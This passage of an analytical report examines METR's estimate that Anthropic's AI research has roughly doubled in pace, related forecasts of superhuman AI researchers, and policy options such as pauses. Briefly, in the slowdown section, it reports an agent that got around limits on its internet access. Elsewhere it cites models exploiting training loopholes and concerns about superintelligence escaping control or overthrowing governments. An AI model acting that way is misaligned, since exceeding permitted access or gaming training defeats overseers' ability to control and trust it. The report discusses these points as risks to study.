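By then, METR had started an investigation that could answer him. Between August and October, its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

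METR's main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes largely from scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

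The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, so Naam could have been right about the models he could see.

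### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the company's acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new staff, better data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, that means AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

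The public can't check this guess of 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reasonably replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

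One piece of evidence that did become public is weak. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such things. Engineers can even get the direction wrong. In 2025 a well-known METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they were working faster.

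Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reached a similar number by another route. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling and works backwards:

1. AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half of it, and only software has sped up, software progress has to be three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
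2. Software progress in turn needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to triple it (√9 = 3). For the whole range, this gives four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up more quickly, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. She settles on about ten times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 depends on the second step's use of the "moderate" row of the table on labour and experiments. A different row would give a very different answer. If labour were a poor substitute for experiments, no amount of extra labour could more than double the speed of software progress, and total progress could speed up by at most half.

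If METR is right that progress has doubled, and that AI is the main cause, then a shortage of chips can't yet be limiting research as much as the strongest form of the objection claims. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further gains over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones. But it said its view had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details.

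### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to treat the risks of automated research more seriously once AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that sentence with what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two, though the company added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false, but the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

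METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had clearly crossed it by the autumn. In early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the filing for its stock-market launch.

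### A faster pace or a runaway one

METR's finding is compatible with the conclusion Cunningham and colleagues reached two months earlier, that the loop wasn't strong enough to sustain itself, because a loop can speed research up a great deal without sustaining itself.

Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. When new staff and chips improve AI software by 10%, the better AI contributes a further 5%. That 5% leads to another 2.5%, and so on, until the total reaches 20%. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the progress from other sources by

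1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

as long as s is below 1. At one half, software progress settles at twice its old pace and stays there. The estimate of 9% per ECI point makes s a little under 0.6, which would eventually make software progress more than twice as fast. If s reaches 1, the sum has no limit and progress keeps accelerating.

A measured doubling therefore can't show which of these is happening. The staff surveys are weak evidence that the loop has become stronger. If self-reported productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the newer model was less than about five ECI points better, the gain per point was above the 15% threshold. But this estimate combines two uncertain numbers, and people who say they are 12 times as productive may not be able to tell that from eight times.

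In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration in AI progress may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues think such a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become much better at the measurable parts of AI research, and so speed up those parts further, without getting better at work that is harder to measure, such as running a charity's database project.

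A narrow loop can also run out of things to improve. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. To make further progress, agents would have to move on to problems such as designing a new kind of model, where testing an idea takes longer. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

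Kirgis and colleagues' test is a good way to watch for that change because agents must answer an open question instead of improving a score. Researchers could repeat it every few months with new unpublished papers. If the original authors began to accept the agents' answers, that would be a sign that AI had started to speed up the part of research that has so far depended most on people.

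## What changes with and without fast research acceleration

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about when an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Patel's median date was 2032, and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) drew on more than a hundred hours he had spent building small language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the tools five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts.

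Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed about AI's inability to learn on the job mostly because they expected research to progress at different speeds. Kokotajlo didn't argue that the problem was easier than Patel thought. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer, which would speed up AI research, and then to automate the research completely, which would speed it up further. Inventions that seemed likely to take until 2032 would then arrive within the same year.

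### How the pace of research changes the date

Suppose human-like learning on the job needs seven years of research at the 2025 pace, so it would arrive in mid-2032. By mid-2028, researchers have done three years of that work. If research then becomes m times as fast, the remaining four years of work take 4/m years.

| Pace after mid-2028, compared with 2025 | Time for the remaining work | Arrival |
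|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 years | Mid-2032 |
| 1.2 times | 3 years 4 months | Late 2031 |
| Twice | 2 years | Mid-2030 |
| Ten times | 5 months | End of 2028 |

Fast research also makes the difficulty of the problem matter less. Someone who thinks learning on the job needs 20 years of research at the 2025 pace would expect it 13 years later than Patel did if the pace never changed. If research became ten times faster after three years, the remaining 17 years of work would take 1.7 years, and the problem would be solved only about 16 months later than if Patel were right about its difficulty.

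METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, so research may already have sped up. If the whole field had kept to the 2025 pace until November 2026 and then moved twice as fast, the ability would arrive around September 2029. For it to arrive by the end of 2028, research would have to average about 2.6 times the 2025 pace from now on. Kokotajlo's date therefore requires research to keep accelerating, and at other companies besides Anthropic.

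In the example, all research speeds up equally, but Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion of Eli Lifland's method that AI may automate engineering well before it can invent new concepts. If half of the remaining four years were inventive work that stayed at human speed, making the other half ten times as fast would leave 2.2 years instead of five months. Another participant replied that published computer science and neuroscience contain many promising untested ideas. Automated researchers could combine them and test the results, and some would work even if most failed. That is plausible if the tests need little compute, but less so if each one needs thousands of chips.

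Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Patel's standard was an AI video editor that understood his preferences after six months. Testing this directly would take six months however fast the AI researchers were, which is longer than all the remaining work would take in the ten-times example.

### AI research first, other abilities soon after

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known version of the fast scenario. In the outline given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The acceleration does not require anyone to solve learning on the job first. The leading model begins 2027 with daily weight updates, and a more efficient way of learning from its own work comes later that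 year, when AI is already doing much of the research.

The scenario's title has misled some readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, which has published several forecasts in 2026. They use three milestones.

| Milestone | What it means |
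|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The second milestone is autonomous competence in one field. The third goes beyond full AGI, since most people aren't top experts at anything. The time between them therefore roughly indicates how long competent but incomplete AI would last in the fast scenario. The estimate is rough because a Superhuman AI Researcher might still be very bad at replacing a charity's donor database, and so might not be a competent autonomous AGI.

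In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder and mid-2030 as Eli Lifland's. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a new method. If AI makes a company's programmers u times as fast, then u − 1 measures the gain, and they assume that this gain doubles at regular intervals. The time until an Automated Coder is then

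doubling time × log₂((u at Automated Coder − 1) / (u today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or spring 2028. He thought 1.04 was about the lowest plausible figure for today's speed-up, which would move the date to spring 2030. So cutting today's gain from 100% to 4% delays the date by only about two years. Changing the doubling time from five months to ten delays it almost as much, so the trend matters more than today's level.

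The METR report on Anthropic changed these forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If they are right, the two could easily arrive less than a year apart.

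They reached similar dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| The trend in staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

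This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row relies on figures from one company. The forecasters also can't check their main input, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. They published quickly and say they don't yet know why their earlier model was wrong. But the second row is more cautious than it might seem, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues, with no further help from automation.

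Lifland's forecasts have also shifted substantially in both directions. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher then fell from about 2030 to 2027 in a few months. He explained his reasons each time, but forecasts that have changed this much could change again with the next report.

Other close observers are less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. In a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo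 put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Patel has changed his mind and accepted Kokotajlo's argument about speed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He thinks this will bring so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he still held that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

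The system that eventually has those abilities may not be a language model. A company with human researchers has products, customers and years of experience tied to its current design. It would have much less reason to keep that design if AI researchers could rebuild everything in a few months. If they found a learning algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, they could use it in the next system immediately.

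### Gaps that close one at a time

If research speeds up only a little, developers will probably fix agents' weaknesses one by one. Marta's office assistant might get reliable notes in 2028, nightly training in 2030 and, some years later, the ability to learn an unfamiliar trade. By then, agents could be running thousands of software businesses and drug programmes.

The gap between competent autonomous AGI and full AGI might even widen for a while. A developer that can profitably enter one trade after another by training a separate agent for each, such as accounting or freight, may prefer that to a risky search for an agent that can learn any trade. But Marta would pay more for an assistant that learned her habits, which gives developers a reason to work on learning too.

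Andrej Karpathy's forecast that fixing the weaknesses of agents would take about a decade fits this picture. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that he based it on 15 years of watching predictions and an average of his intuitions. Karpathy also expects AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year, which would make the economy only 22% larger after ten years. Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for useful agents, but less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI.

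Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This forecast doesn't include a date for AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI strictly, as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' numbers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), if treated as one person's view. The panel answered months before METR's report, and the institute thinks the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

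Definitions affect other group forecasts just as much. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a more strictly defined "general" AI in October 2032. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 researchers how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question described AGI.

The best recent evidence for the slow scenario is Ramez Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on the company's real research tasks than *AI 2027* predicted. But Naam used very little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hadn't published enough. He and METR could both be right, since they studied different companies and METR relied heavily on benchmark scores.

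### Preparation, warning signs and lessons

In the ten-times example, a government that started preparing when research sped up would have five months before AI could learn any office job. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, and nobody could retrain a workforce. At 1.2 times the old pace, the same government would have more than three years and could see how the first agents affected employers before deciding what to do.

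Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That is a much more extreme milestone than full AGI.

The early signs of fast acceleration would mostly appear inside AI companies. A customer who judged progress by products on sale could have missed the change at Anthropic. The share of research that AI directs is a more useful sign than product quality. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", although people still direct the work. Without fast acceleration, outsiders would have more evidence. Scores on tests such as Continual Learning Bench would rise over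 several years, and insurers and hospitals would find out what agents still couldn't learn.

A government can't wait to find out whether AI research will accelerate quickly, because if it does, the signs might come too late. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A rule requiring audits of companies when AI began to direct most of their research would be useful in both cases, but a crash programme that spent its whole budget by next December would not.

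The pace of research also affects how much people can learn from today's agents. In the slow scenario, the agent of 2031 is probably developed from Codex or Claude Code. Safety researchers could repeat their tests after each change and see which results still held. Thane Ruthenis's warning that a small change could make a safe agent dangerous would still apply, but developers would have more time to notice if that happened.

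In the fast scenario, AI might replace the design before people had finished studying it. Christiano expects better grading of models' work and fixes for the loopholes they exploit in training to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI will find the solution during the acceleration. Relying on this is risky, because people would have to use the AI's solution before they could be sure the AI was trustworthy.

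The need for new training runs might give people a little more time. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to reflect that a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which slowed the predicted acceleration somewhat. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

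### Deliberate slowing

How fast AI research could move is a separate question from how fast companies and governments will let it move. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, but also a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it. Their overall forecast is 35%. *AI 2027* also separates the two questions, with one ending for a race and another for a slowdown.

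The pauses of 2026 were short. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By early December GPT-6.2 Astra was out, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

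These pauses probably delayed full AGI by weeks at most. METR's investigation at Anthropic overlapped with them and still found the faster pace. Partial restrictions can also lose some of their effect, as when OpenAI's August security rules freed chips and researchers quickly moved other experiments onto them.

A one-month pause always gives lawmakers one more month, but it holds back ten times as much progress if research is going ten times as fast. A company that can pause only once might therefore want to wait until research speeds up. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, worries that companies may no longer be able to pause by then. If they can't protect their models and research secrets, China could steal them in the middle of the acceleration, and the companies would then feel unable to stop even if their own models were getting out of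 control. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security improves, and argues for slowing down now so that they can slow down more later.

In September, while METR was still investigating Anthropic's acceleration, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Companies that agreed to a common pace would need a way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested measuring how well its base models predict text, which is easy to calculate but may miss improvements from later training or scaffolds.

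Kokotajlo's group wants a much longer delay. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* describes its "Plan A", which would use global regulation to move superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is far longer than the three and a half years between the fastest and slowest rows of the timing example, so an effective agreement could affect the date more than the technical factors under debate.

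Governments could also use regulation to deliberately lengthen the time between competent autonomous AGI and full AGI. If they let companies sell agents but limited automated AI research, dependable agents could spread through the economy for years before anyone built full AGI. The world would then look much like the slow scenario, even if fast acceleration were technically possible.

### Which views depend on acceleration

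| View | Claim that doesn't need acceleration | Claim that does |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model systems will reach full AGI | Developers can add or train the missing abilities | Lifland's estimate of about a year from five-times-faster research to AGI |
| A different kind of AI is needed | Language models lack something essential | Language-model agents could soon discover the replacement |
| Autonomous competence comes first | Agents can run long projects in settled fields before they can learn any field | Vladimir Nesov's route from reliable agents to full AGI |

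Seth Herd's five-year forecast relies on human developers making fairly small additions, so it could come true at the 2025 pace of research. Fast acceleration might bring his date forward, but it could also make him wrong that the first full AGI will be a language-model system, because AI researchers might find a better design before anyone has finished improving the memory of language-model agents.

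Byrnes could be right that full AGI requires a new kind of AI, whether or not research accelerates quickly. In 2025, when people did nearly all the research, he guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 25 years. If language-model agents can make the necessary discoveries, the longer estimates look less plausible, and people would have less time to prepare for this new kind of AI. Otherwise, the agents may speed up engineering enormously without bringing full AGI much closer.

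Nesov's argument depends the most on acceleration, because he expects agents that lack important abilities to produce successors that have them. Without acceleration, he could still be right that dependable agents come first. The agent that runs a software business but can't learn marine insurance would then be an ordinary part of the economy for years instead of being replaced within a few months.

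The clearest test of Kokotajlo's reasoning would come after AI had taken over AI research. If research became ten times as fast and that agent still couldn't learn insurance two years later, either the missing ability needed far more than seven years of ordinary research or the acceleration left out the kind of research it required.
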